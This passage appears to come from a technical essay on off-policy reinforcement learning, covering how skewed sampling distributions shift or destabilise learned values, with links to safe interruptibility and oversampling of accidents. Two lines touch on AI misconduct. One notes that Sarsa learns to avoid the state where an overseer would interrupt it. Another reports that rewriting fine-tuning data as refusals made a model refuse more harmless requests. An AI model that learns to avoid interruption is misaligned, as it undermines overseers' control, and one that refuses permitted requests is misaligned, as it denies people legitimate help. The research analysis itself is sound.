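*Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation* (Hallak and Mannor, 2017) shows how far apart two solutions can be when the policies are almost the same. Its example has 100 states in a row. At each step the agent moves one state left or right, and a move past either end leaves it where it is. The behaviour policy moves left with probability 0.51, and the target policy moves right with probability 0.51. States in the right half give a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the discount factor is 0.99.

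The small difference in each step adds up, so the target policy spends about 4% of its time in the rightmost state and the behaviour policy about 0.08%. The target policy's true values run from 0.21 at the left end to 99.97 at the right end.

The learner has a single parameter $\theta$, which is its estimate for all 100 states. When the updates follow the behaviour policy's distribution, $\theta$ settles at 11.92. When they follow the target policy's distribution, it settles at 88.08. Since the estimate for the next state is always $\theta$ too, the fixed point is easy to work out. If a share $x$ of the updates comes from the right half, then

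$$\theta = x + 0.99\,\theta, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = 100x$$

The behaviour policy spends 11.92% of its time in the right half and the target policy 88.08%. Every update target correctly assumes that the agent will follow the target policy from then on, but the learner's estimate, 11.92, does not depend on the transition probabilities $P$ and so contains no information about that policy. The learner would reach the same estimate for the behaviour policy, so a developer who used it to compare the two policies on the recorded data would rate them equal.

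Hallak and Mannor prefer 88.08 because it better represents what would happen if someone deployed the target policy. They reach it by multiplying each update by the ratio of how often the two policies visit the state. This ratio must also be estimated, and they concede that it can be learned exactly only when the state space is small enough for a table, in which case off-policy learning would have worked anyway. In larger problems, they approximate the ratio with features as well. Emphatic weighting, a related correction, also moves the fixed point, but generally not all the way to the one they prefer.

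Approximating 100 states with a single number is crude, and one might expect the sampling mix to matter little when the features are nearly good enough.

### Good features, bad fixed point

Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, shows that nearly good enough is no protection. When the data come from the target policy itself, a bound due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy limits the damage:

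$$\lVert \Phi w - V \rVert_D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \lVert \Pi_D V - V \rVert_D$$

The double bars with subscript $D$ denote the root-mean-square size of a list, weighted by the sampling distribution. The right-hand norm is the smallest error any weights could achieve. At a discount of 0.99, the error at the fixed point is at most 100 times as large. In Kolter's example, which uses off-policy data, the error has no such limit.

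It has two states, and from either one the agent is equally likely to move to either. The discount is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. There is one weight, and the features are 1 and $1.05 + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a weight of 1 gives estimates of 1 and 1.051, which are almost perfect. Putting this $\epsilon$ into Kolter's formula for the fixed point gives:

| Share of updates from the first state | Weight at the fixed point |
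|---|---|
| 50% (the target policy's own share) | 0.998 |
| 70% | 1.31 |
| 71% | 3.68 |
| 71.1% | 10.5 |
| 71.2% | −5.27 |
| 72% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.96 |

This happens because the weight moves the targets as well as the estimates. Raising it by 1 raises the target in both states by about 1.015, but raises the estimate by only 1 in the first state and by 1.051 in the second. Near a share of 71.1%, these differences cancel, so $A$ is almost zero and changing the weight hardly changes the average gap between estimates and targets. The weight then has to move very far to offset a mismatch of 0.001. The error grows without bound as the share approaches the critical value.

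Above the critical share, ordinary TD moves away from the fixed point, but a method that solves $Aw = b$ directly, such as least-squares TD, still finds it. At 71.2%, such a method would return a weight of −5.27, which would give negative estimates for two states whose true values are positive and rank the states in the wrong order. Kolter concludes that convergence is not a sufficient test of an off-policy algorithm.

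*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019) describes this result as holding even when the features represent the values perfectly. But the example needs a small misfit, because with $\epsilon = 0$ the formula gives a weight of exactly 1 at every share except the critical one, where the equation has no unique solution.

### Which sampling distributions are safe?

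The on-policy bound depends on the fact that averaging over next states never makes a list of values larger, if one measures size with the target policy's own state frequencies. Kolter asks for something weaker, which other distributions can also satisfy. For every choice of weights,

$$\lVert \Pi_D P \Phi w \rVert_D \le \lVert \Phi w \rVert_D$$

In words, taking a list of estimates that the learner can represent, averaging it over next states and projecting the result must not make it larger. Under this condition,

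$$\lVert \Phi w - V \rVert_D \le \frac{1 + \gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}\, \lVert \Pi_D V - V \rVert_D$$

$\kappa$ is $\sqrt{\max_s r(s) / \min_s r(s)}$, where $r(s)$ is the frequency of state $s$ under the target policy divided by its frequency in the data. For on-policy data, $\kappa$ equals 1.

In the two-state example, the condition holds when the first state supplies at most about 51% of the updates. This excludes the dangerous region around 71%, but also 90%, where the fixed point is fairly good. The condition is therefore enough to guarantee a bound, but it isn't necessary for a good fixed point.

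The condition also protects less than it may seem to. Hallak and Mannor's chain satisfies it, because a constant estimate is still the same constant after averaging and projection. For that chain, $\kappa$ is about 52, and the bound allows an error about 5,300 times the best achievable. The condition rules out the unbounded error in Kolter's example, but it allows the estimate to fall from 88 to 12.

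Kolter's method finds the distribution nearest to the data that meets the condition and reweights the samples to match it. On randomly generated problems, this lowered the error of off-policy TD by amounts ranging from minor to large. *Projected Off-Policy Q-Learning (POP-QL) for Stabilizing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the bound and the reweighting to problems with actions. *Average-Reward Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Function Approximation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly stricter version of the condition, which it needs for agents that maximise average reward, and reports that this version held reasonably often in random problems. If a developer oversampled accidents on purpose, the reweighting may remove some of the extra weight on them.

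Bootstrapping less often is another way to limit the error. An agent can add up $n$ actual rewards before it uses an estimate, which multiplies that estimate by $\gamma^n$ in the target. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that once $n$ is large enough, the largest error in any state is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma^n \lVert \Pi_D \rVert_\infty}$$

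times the largest error of the projected true values, where $\lVert \Pi_D \rVert_\infty$ is the most by which the projection can enlarge the biggest entry of a list. In Kolter's example at a share of 71.1%, using 100 steps brings this factor down to about 1.6. But the projection still depends on the sampling mix, so the solution can still shift. The data must also contain long stretches in which the agent followed the target policy, and frequent interruptions make those rare.

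Whether a better estimator could avoid the problem altogether depends on what the data cover. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) compares an estimator's error with the smallest error that any weights could achieve. Without bootstrapping, ordinary regression achieves that minimum when error is measured under the sampling distribution. The go-or-stay agent's weight was therefore already the best possible for its mix of samples.

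With bootstrapping, two things can multiply the error: transitions from well-sampled states into rarely sampled ones, and a matrix $A$ that is close to singular, as in Kolter's example. Amortila and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary sampling distributions, no estimator can do much better than least-squares TD in the worst case. But if the data cover every state and error is measured by its largest value in any state, another estimator's error is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the minimum, even in Kolter's example. This estimator models rewards and transitions separately for each distinct set of feature values. Kolter's two states have different features, so it treats each state separately, as a table would. In larger problems, it needs more data as the number of distinct sets grows.

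## Does a larger network remove the effect of the sampling mix?

A larger network can remove the effect of the sampling mix, at least for the states in the data. If a network fits the right value in every sampled state, every term of the weighted error is zero, so the same values minimize the error however the states are weighted. In the go-or-stay example, a network that can tell A from B learns the same values as a table, as long as some attempts get through. With bootstrapping, the projection likewise has no effect if the network can represent every set of targets that comes up during training.

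A perfect fit to the data has two drawbacks. It does not determine the network's estimates outside the data, and it makes oversampling useless as a safety tool. Safe interruptibility requires that the estimates not depend on how often an overseer interrupted the network, but then they also will not depend on how often a developer replayed its accidents.

### Three weights for two yards

A small extension of the yard example shows both drawbacks. Suppose the robot has one weight for dry yards, one for wet yards and one for yards in general. Its estimate for each yard is the weight for that type of yard plus the general weight. The three weights start at −2, −2 and 2, so both estimates start at 0.

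Each dry trip moves the dry and general weights by the same amount, and each wet trip does the same to the wet and general weights. If $a$ is the total change from dry trips and $b$ the total change from wet trips, a perfect fit requires

$$2a + b = 1, \qquad a + 2b = -1$$

The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, which gives final weights of −1, −3 and 2. This calculation does not use the proportion of wet trips.

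When the robot first encounters an icy yard, only the general weight applies. Its estimate is 2, higher than for the dry yard, purely because of the starting weights. No mix of dry and wet trips would change this.

The mix does affect the path to the solution. If nearly all the early trips are dry, $a$ reaches 0.5 before $b$ has moved much. The dry estimate is then correct, but the wet estimate is 0.5, so a robot whose training stopped there would go out in the rain.

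Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary unweighted training. Their result for squared error covers linear models with more parameters than training examples, and very wide neural networks. It holds even if the developer changes the example weights during training, provided they settle at positive values. As the network gets wider, the difference between the predictions from weighted and unweighted training shrinks to zero at every input, including those outside the training set.

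The theorem assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the network is wide enough to behave almost like a linear model. It also assumes fixed targets, which Q-learning does not have.

### Q-learning with known answers

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, tested networks with moving targets on eight problems small enough to solve exactly: four grid mazes, a chain of states in which a wrong move sends the agent back to the start, a pendulum, a car that must rock its way out of a valley, and a random graph. The networks had two layers of 4 to 256 units each.

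The experiments used three versions of fitted Q-iteration. The exact version computes the target for every state and action from the known rules of the problem, so it has no sampling noise or missing data. The sampled version estimates targets from observed transitions. The replay version does the same, but draws the transitions from a store of past experience.

In the exact version, small networks earned lower returns, and their solutions were often much worse than the best approximation the same network could represent. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because a bootstrapping learner has to represent every set of values along the way, not just the final one. Larger networks earned higher returns and came closer to their best approximation. Values diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments with networks, where a run counted as divergent if its largest value exceeded ten times the correct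 one. In other experiments, on Atari games, however, larger Q-networks were less stable.

Values can grow without limit under a linear learner even if every state and action has a positive weight. In Kolter's two-state example, with 90% of the weight on the first state, each round of fitting multiplies the distance from the fixed point by about 1.01, so the error keeps growing. This contradicts the argument in an appendix that positive weights rule out such growth.

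Fu and colleagues then varied the weighting in the exact version. They compared:

- equal weights for every state and action
- the frequencies produced by the current policy, the optimal policy or random actions
- frequencies pooled over all the policies so far, or over the last ten
- weights proportional to the current error.

Equal weights, frequencies pooled over all past policies, and error-based weights gave the highest returns at every network size. With 256 units per layer, more uniform weightings still tended to give higher returns. The weighting therefore mattered even in a large network, even though the network was trained on every state with exact targets.

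This is consistent with the perfect-fit argument, which requires a positive weight everywhere and a complete fit. The optimal policy's frequencies give no weight to actions that policy never takes, and a limited number of training steps may leave the low-weight states badly fitted. Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that broad weightings shrink the error faster from one round to the next.

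The advantage of broad weightings was less clear with replayed samples. Scores, as a fraction of an expert's return, ranged from 0.17 to 0.45 with 16 units per layer and from 0.21 to 0.51 with 64, so the larger network did not narrow the gap between weightings. Equal weights scored only 0.19 with the smaller network and 0.25 with the larger. Weighting by the current policy's frequencies scored 0.45 and 0.39, and prioritized replay scored 0.42 and 0.49.

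Returns were highest with a moderate number of training steps per sample, because further steps made the networks overfit. A well-tuned Q-learner may therefore stop training before it reaches the perfect fit at which the sampling mix would no longer matter.

### How the effect of weights fades

An image classifier's targets are fixed, so the effect of weighting is easier to isolate. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and counted how many test images the network labelled as dogs.

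Early in training, the ratio had a large effect on this count. After 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. The differently weighted networks also agreed on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took the majority label from nine runs, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label. Runs that shared a weighting but started from different random weights agreed 78% of the time. (The majority votes remove some randomness, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

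The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, explains the fading. For an example that the network already classifies well, the loss is roughly $e^{-cm}$, where $m$ measures how far the example is from the decision boundary and $c$ is the overall scale of the network's outputs. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing $c$. Giving the example a weight $u$ changes its loss to

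$$u\,e^{-cm} = e^{-c\,(m - \ln u / c)}$$

A weight of $u$ therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln u / c$. For a weight of 256, the shift is about 5.5 when $c$ is 1 and 0.055 when $c$ is 100. As $c$ grows, a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, which depends on the positions of the examples and not on the number of copies of each.

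Anything that keeps $c$ small should preserve some of the effect, and the experiments fit this. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, preserved part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the scale and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

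Stopping training early also preserves the effect of weighting, and ordinary training may stop early enough. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Byrd and Lipton worry that the strength of the weighting then depends on the stopping time or the weight penalty, and that nobody has a principled way of choosing either to get the intended effect.

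Removing examples of one class, by contrast, did change the predictions permanently, and reweighting the loss afterwards did not restore the balance.

### Protecting rare groups

Dangerous cases are usually rare, and they may break a pattern that holds in most of the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this by training networks to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so a network that relies partly on gender will be right most of the time. A second task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water.

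Their method, group DRO, shifts weight during training towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives each network's test accuracy, in percent, on the group where that accuracy was lowest.

| Training | Hair colour, ordinary | Hair colour, group DRO | Birds, ordinary | Birds, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight decay | 37.8 | 86.7 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
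| Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

Without strong weight decay or early stopping, the networks fitted almost every example, and group DRO made no difference on the hair-colour task. It did help on the bird task, so a near-perfect fit doesn't always cancel the weighting completely. Weight decay and early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group a lot when combined with group DRO, but lowered it under ordinary training because the network lost accuracy on the rare cases first.

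Sampling every group equally often, with the penalty and stopping time tuned, raised the worst group's accuracy on hair colour from 47.8% to 83.3%. But when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered the worst group's accuracy slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%. Equal sampling can therefore fail even when the model is not trained until it fits the training data perfectly.

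Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied the size of the network while giving rare groups extra weight. When classifying hair colour, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on, while large networks that fitted all the training data misclassified more than 60%. The small network could not fit everything, so the extra weight pushed it towards features that also worked for blond men. The large networks could use gender to predict hair colour for most people and memorise the exceptions.

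Discarding common examples worked much better. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4% of the photographs, but a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. Relying on the shortcut helps a network fit the training data when the shortcut explains thousands of examples and leaves only a few to memorise, but with equal groups it fails on as many examples as it explains. For the same reason, in their simulations, increasing the network's size no longer raised error on the rare groups once all groups were the same size.

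### Making the weights count again

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the size of the network is not to blame. They replace the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls more slowly, such as $1/(cm)$. A weight $u$ then gives

$$\frac{u}{cm} = \frac{1}{c\,(m/u)}$$

so it has the same effect as dividing the example's distance from the boundary by $u$, whatever the scale. In tests on unbalanced sets of animal pictures and celebrity photographs, this loss raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy, even with networks trained past a perfect fit. The weights often had to be larger than the imbalance itself would suggest. In the setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, a class ten times rarer needed a weight of around 1,000.

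Q-learning normally uses squared error, for which a weight penalty is a less convenient remedy. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network with a weight penalty still reaches a training error below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of one trained without example weights by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The penalty therefore has to worsen the fit noticeably before the example weights can have much effect. Zhai and colleagues instead suggest more data or a better starting point, since both affect the solution even when the fit is perfect.

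Restoring the weights' influence also brings back the trade-off between groups. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) finds that adjusting the weights to reduce errors on the rare group increases errors on the majority.

### Weights in large language models

A language model can't reduce its loss on ordinary text to zero, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The mix of training text should therefore keep some influence however large the model is. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls the weights given to whole domains of text critically important for efficiency and effectiveness. Developers can choose these weights by experimenting on small models, since the ranking of mixtures largely carries over to large ones. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method that improved overall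 performance by giving more weight to examples with a higher loss.

Results for individual fine-tuning examples are much weaker. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which examples did most to make four open-weight models (roughly one to seven billion parameters) decline unanswerable questions. They then either doubled the weight of 2.5% of the training set or deleted it. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a steady relationship between weight and behaviour either.

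Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked far better than giving the examples more weight, and this was also true for refusing harmful requests. A seven-billion-parameter model initially scored 0.79 on one safety benchmark. It scored 0.78 after the weight of the examples expected to help most was doubled, and 0.88 after their answers were rewritten as refusals. But the rewritten data also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on a test of this fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

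These models may not have been close to a perfect fit, so the fading Byrd and Lipton observed may not be the reason. A simpler possibility is that extra weight only strengthens what the model already learns from an example, which may have little to do with the behaviour the developer wants.

### When oversampling dangerous cases changes behaviour

Replaying the same 50 recorded accidents a hundred times as often will probably change the agent's behaviour if the network is too small to fit everything, if training stops early, or if a penalty prevents a close fit. In Q-learning, it may also change the behaviour of an agent with a large network, because the targets keep moving and each fit is incomplete. Under the same conditions, an overseer's interruptions can shift what the agent learns, so the developer can't assume that replay will affect the agent's behaviour but interruptions won't.

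If the network fits all the data anyway, copying the 50 accidents adds little. The network will give the right values for them with or without the copies, but it may have memorised them and still give the wrong value for a new accident. Fifty new accidents of different kinds would be more useful, because they add situations the network has to fit. Discarding some of the ordinary experience might also help, provided the developer chooses what to discard without looking at the outcomes.

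Low error on the replayed accidents can't distinguish these cases, because a network that has memorised those accidents would have it too. The developer needs to test the network on accidents kept out of training and compare it with a network trained for the same time without the oversampling. The comparison has to be repeated if training continues, because a benefit seen after three passes through the data may be gone after a hundred.

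## When do skewed data make the learned values diverge?

A skewed mix of data can also stop a learner from reaching any solution. This can happen even when the weights can represent the true values exactly, which means the true values solve the projected Bellman equation under every mix. The learner may start close to the true values and still move away.

### One weight that runs away

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The learner has one weight, $w$, and estimates the values as $w$ for state 1 and $2w$ for state 2. Both estimates are correct when $w = 0$.

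If $w$ instead starts at 1, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the target in state 1 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1. The gap is 0.8, so the update raises $w$ to 1.08. But this also raises state 2's estimate to 2.16 and state 1's target to 1.944. The gap is now 0.864, so another update in state 1 would raise $w$ by even more.

Only updates in state 2 lower $w$. There the target is 1.944 and the estimate is 2.16, a gap of −0.216. TD multiplies the gap by the state's feature, here 2, so $w$ falls by 0.1 × 2 × 0.216 = 0.043, to 1.037. After one update in each state, $w$ is therefore higher than it was at the start. After 500 such pairs of updates, it is about 70 million.

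If shares $d_1$ and $d_2$ of the updates come from the two states, the expected change in $w$ is proportional to

$$w\left[\, d_1(2\gamma - 1) - 4\,d_2(1-\gamma) \right]$$

When the bracket is positive, $w$ moves away from 0, however small the step size. If the two states supply equal shares of the updates, this happens at any discount above 5/6. For $w$ to move toward 0, state 2 has to supply more than two thirds of the updates at a discount of 0.9, and more than 96% at 0.99.

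An agent left alone in this world passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2, so its own experience easily meets the requirement. But suppose an overseer carries the agent back to state 1 after every ten steps in state 2, and the learner discards the record of being carried, as El Mhamdi and colleagues propose for interruptions. The data then contain ten updates in state 2 for each one in state 1. At a discount of 0.9, this ratio is high enough, because it only has to exceed two. At 0.99, it has to be at least 25, so $w$ grows without limit. Under the same interruptions, values stored in a table would converge to 0 in both states.

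### Baird's counterexample

The learned values can diverge even with several weights. Baird's counterexample from 1995, which Murphy (2024) also describes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, has seven states and eight weights. One action always leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the six "upper" states at random. The target policy always takes the first action. The behaviour policy takes it one time in seven, so it visits all seven states equally often. The rewards are all 0 and the discount is 0.99.

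The estimate is $2w_i + w_8$ for upper state $i$ and $w_7 + 2w_8$ for the seventh state, so all the states share $w_8$. If every weight starts at 1 except $w_7$, which starts at 10, the estimates are 3 for the upper states and 12 for the seventh. Under the target policy every state leads to the seventh, so every target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each upper state's estimate is 8.88 below its target, and the six together raise $w_8$ by 53.28 times the step size. The seventh state's estimate is 0.12 above its target and its feature for $w_8$ is 2, so it lowers $w_8$ by only 0.24 times the step size. The increase in $w_8$ also raises the target, because the target depends on the seventh state's estimate, which includes $2w_8$.

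The weights diverge for any positive step size. They also diverge if the learner uses exact averages and updates every state at once, so noise isn't the cause. They converge if the learner instead draws its updates from the target policy's own distribution.

These eight weights can represent any list of seven values, so the learner has as much capacity as a table. If it fitted each set of targets completely before computing the next, it would behave like a table and converge. It diverges because each small update also changes the targets. A network large enough to fit all its data can therefore still diverge if its targets keep changing before it finishes fitting them.

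### Why a linear learner converges on its own data

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that TD learning with linear estimates of a fixed policy's values converges with probability 1 if the data come from following that policy. The theorem requires that no feature is redundant, that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that the state frequencies settle in the long run.

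The proof measures errors using those frequencies. Averaging over next states never enlarges an error on this measure, the discount shrinks it, and the projection never enlarges it either. If $w^*$ is the fixed point and $u(w)$ is the average update at weights $w$, before the step size, it follows that

$$(w - w^*)^\top u(w) \le -(1-\gamma)\, \lVert \Phi w - \Phi w^* \rVert_D^2$$

The left side is negative when the average update moves the weights closer to the fixed point $w^*$, so the inequality means that the weights tend to move towards $w^*$ wherever they start. In the two-state example with equal shares and a discount of 0.9, the left side is $+0.2w^2$, so the weight moves away from $w^*$.

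The on-policy bound that Kolter starts from is one case of the theorem's limit on the error at the fixed point:

$$\lVert \Phi w^* - V \rVert_D \le \frac{1 - \lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \lVert \Pi_D V - V \rVert_D$$

$\lambda$ controls how much the learner bootstraps. At $\lambda = 0$ the learner uses the estimate at the next state, at $\lambda = 1$ it uses the complete return, and in between it blends returns of different lengths. At a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in the bound falls from 100 at $\lambda = 0$ to about 11 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 1 at $\lambda = 1$. In a footnote, the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a sharper bound. Its factor at $\lambda = 0$ is $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about 7 instead of 100.

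Other sampling distributions have no such guarantee. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter version of the paper, describes a counterexample for any pair of different distributions. If the discount is close enough to 1, there is a task whose long-run frequencies match the first distribution, but a linear TD learner diverges on it when sampling from the second. So no skewed distribution is safe for all tasks and features, though some skews are harmless on particular tasks. For example, at a discount of 0.9, the two-state learner converges with 70% of its updates in state 2, although an agent following the policy would spend nearly all its time there.

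The theorem assumes that the policy stays fixed, whereas an agent normally changes its policy as its estimates improve. It also covers only linear estimates, and neural networks are nonlinear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear learner, with three states and one parameter, that diverges even on data from the policy it evaluates. As the parameter grows, the learner's estimates spiral outward, and the point on the spiral nearest to the targets always lies further out. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether a neural network could behave this way.

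### Removing one part of the triad

Removing any one part of the deadly triad prevents divergence in the two-state example. With a table instead of a shared weight, raising the estimate for state 1 doesn't change the estimate for state 2, and both entries go to 0. On-policy data include enough updates from state 2 to correct its estimate. Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, which is always 0. The expected change in $w$ is then proportional to $-(d_1 + 4d_2)w$, so $w$ moves towards 0 under any mix of the two states.

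Reducing bootstrapping can be enough to prevent divergence. With $n$-step returns, the target for state 1 is $\gamma^n \times 2w$. If the discount is 0.9 and $n = 7$, the target is about $0.96w$, so even a learner that updated only state 1 would converge.

A safety designer may find each of these hard to use. Tables are impractical for large problems. Without off-policy learning, the agent learns the value of its actual behaviour, interruptions included, which is how Sarsa came to avoid the state in which an overseer would stop it. Multi-step returns can have the same drawback. In the version that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, the target adds up the rewards actually received over $n$ steps, so an interruption during those steps affects the learned value. The learner becomes more stable but loses some of the indifference to interruption that one-step Q-learning had.

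### Soft divergence in 57 Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN) combines all three parts of the triad. It estimates action values with a neural network, bootstraps after one step, and learns from stored experience that older versions of its policy produced. It still learned to play many Atari games well, which is surprising given the linear counterexamples.

To find out when the triad causes trouble in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants in 336 settings on 57 games, with three repeats of each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, too short for the best possible scores but long enough to follow the values. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed

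$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

A run counted as showing "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded 100 in magnitude. This threshold is generous, since realistic values in these games are usually much smaller.

No run diverged without limit, which would have produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, but soft divergence was common. Its frequency depended on how the agent computed the value of the next state. Q-learning uses the highest estimated action value, which favours actions that the network happens to overestimate and so pushes the targets up. Choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another can reduce this bias. One of the two can be the target network, the frozen copy that deep Q-learning uses to compute its targets. These agents refreshed it every 10,000 frames. Evaluating the action with this copy also prevents an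 update from immediately changing its own target.

| Method | Network that chooses the next action | Network that evaluates it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Older copy | Current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Older copy | Older copy | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Older copy | About 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning corrects the overestimation but still evaluates actions with the network being trained. The drop from 61% to 33% therefore suggests that overestimation caused a large part of the instability. Double Q-learning also corrects the overestimation, and it adds protection by evaluating actions with the older copy of the network.

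A target network doesn't remove the underlying problem. In the two-state example with equal shares, a learner that fits $w$ completely to each frozen set of targets multiplies $w$ by $1.2\gamma$ each time. At a discount of 0.9, that factor is 1.08, so $w$ still diverges, though each round takes longer. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves more generally that a learner that completes each fit to a frozen target is performing fitted value iteration. Freezing the target can make learning steadier, but it doesn't change the fixed point.

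The other settings varied the three parts of the triad:

- **Bootstrapping.** With one-step targets, 94% of the Q-learning runs had soft divergence. With ten-step targets, 21% did.
- **Sampling.** Prioritized replay chose experiences in proportion to their error raised to a power between 0 (uniform sampling) and 2. Going from uniform sampling to the strongest prioritization raised the rate from 52% to 77% for Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.
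- **Network size.** The smallest networks had soft divergence in 53% of Q-learning runs and larger ones in 67%. For double Q-learning, size made little difference.

The result for network size contradicted the paper's hypothesis that a larger network would behave more like a table. Fu and colleagues saw divergence in under 1% of their experiments with networks, but on much smaller problems and with a different threshold.

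Importance weighting reduced the effect of prioritization somewhat. Without the weighting, the rate was up to 10% higher, mainly under strong prioritization. The correction used an exponent $\beta$ of only 0.4, so these runs did not test a complete correction. Even a complete one would only have restored uniform sampling from the stored experience, which is itself off-policy.

### Unrealistic values and poor scores

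Settings with unrealistic values tended to produce worse play. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the largest value estimates in each setting with the median score across the games. Settings whose estimates stayed below 100 scored well more often, while many with higher, implausible estimates scored poorly. Settings that used one-step targets or either of the two strongest levels of prioritization often had both implausible estimates and low scores.

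This is only a loose correlation. In some Q-learning runs, values were around 1,000 and the agent still played reasonably well. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, and a bias that inflates all their values by a similar amount leaves the ranking intact. Larger networks had more soft divergence under Q-learning, yet the best-scoring settings used large networks. The best setting combined a large network with ten-step returns, uniform replay and plain Q-learning, which was the least stable of the four methods on average.

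The estimates often rose above a million and later fell back below 100. A small change to the two-state example reproduces this. Let the estimates be $w(1 + u)$ and $w(2 + u)$, where the learner adjusts both $w$ and $u$. While $u$ is near 0, the second estimate is about twice the first and $w$ grows as before. But the updates also raise $u$, which brings the ratio of the estimates closer to 1, so the target for state 1 exceeds its estimate by a smaller proportion. With equal shares and a discount of 0.9, $w$ starts to shrink once $u$ passes about 2.4, and both estimates then fall to 0. Extra parameters may give a deep network similar ways to recover, although nobody has proved that it must do so.

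### Stability in current deep value learning

Researchers still treat instability as an open problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings as a practical weakness of the field. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) traces instability to feedback through bootstrapped targets, noise in the choice of the highest-valued action, and a network that gradually becomes less able to learn as its sampling distribution keeps changing.

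Target networks remain common, but refreshing the copy less often makes its targets more out of date as well as more stable. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) eases this tradeoff by concentrating updates on experiences for which the current network and the copy largely agree. This raised the median peak score by 38% on a set of ten Atari games, but it also changes the sampling distribution again. If a developer has oversampled accidents, and the two networks disagree most about accidents, the method could undo part of that oversampling.

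A skewed choice of training tasks may make learning less stable even when an agent learns from its own current behaviour. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated physics puzzles using PPO, which collects new data with each version of the policy. Some agents drew puzzles from a fixed distribution, while others used prioritized level replay, which returns more often to puzzles where the agent did better than its value network predicted. After two billion steps, the agents with prioritized replay earned more reward, but their value networks ranked outcomes less accurately and their updates were larger. On the most complex puzzles, the replay system kept choosing ones that the agent rarely solved.

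Obando-Ceron and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove the replay caused the damage. They then kept the same rule for choosing puzzles but changed the learner, capping the size of its weights and having the value network predict probabilities for a range of possible values instead of a single number. Agents with both changes solved more puzzles, and their value networks ranked outcomes more accurately. A developer who needs a skewed mix may therefore be able to keep it and make the learner more robust.

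### Replaying near misses

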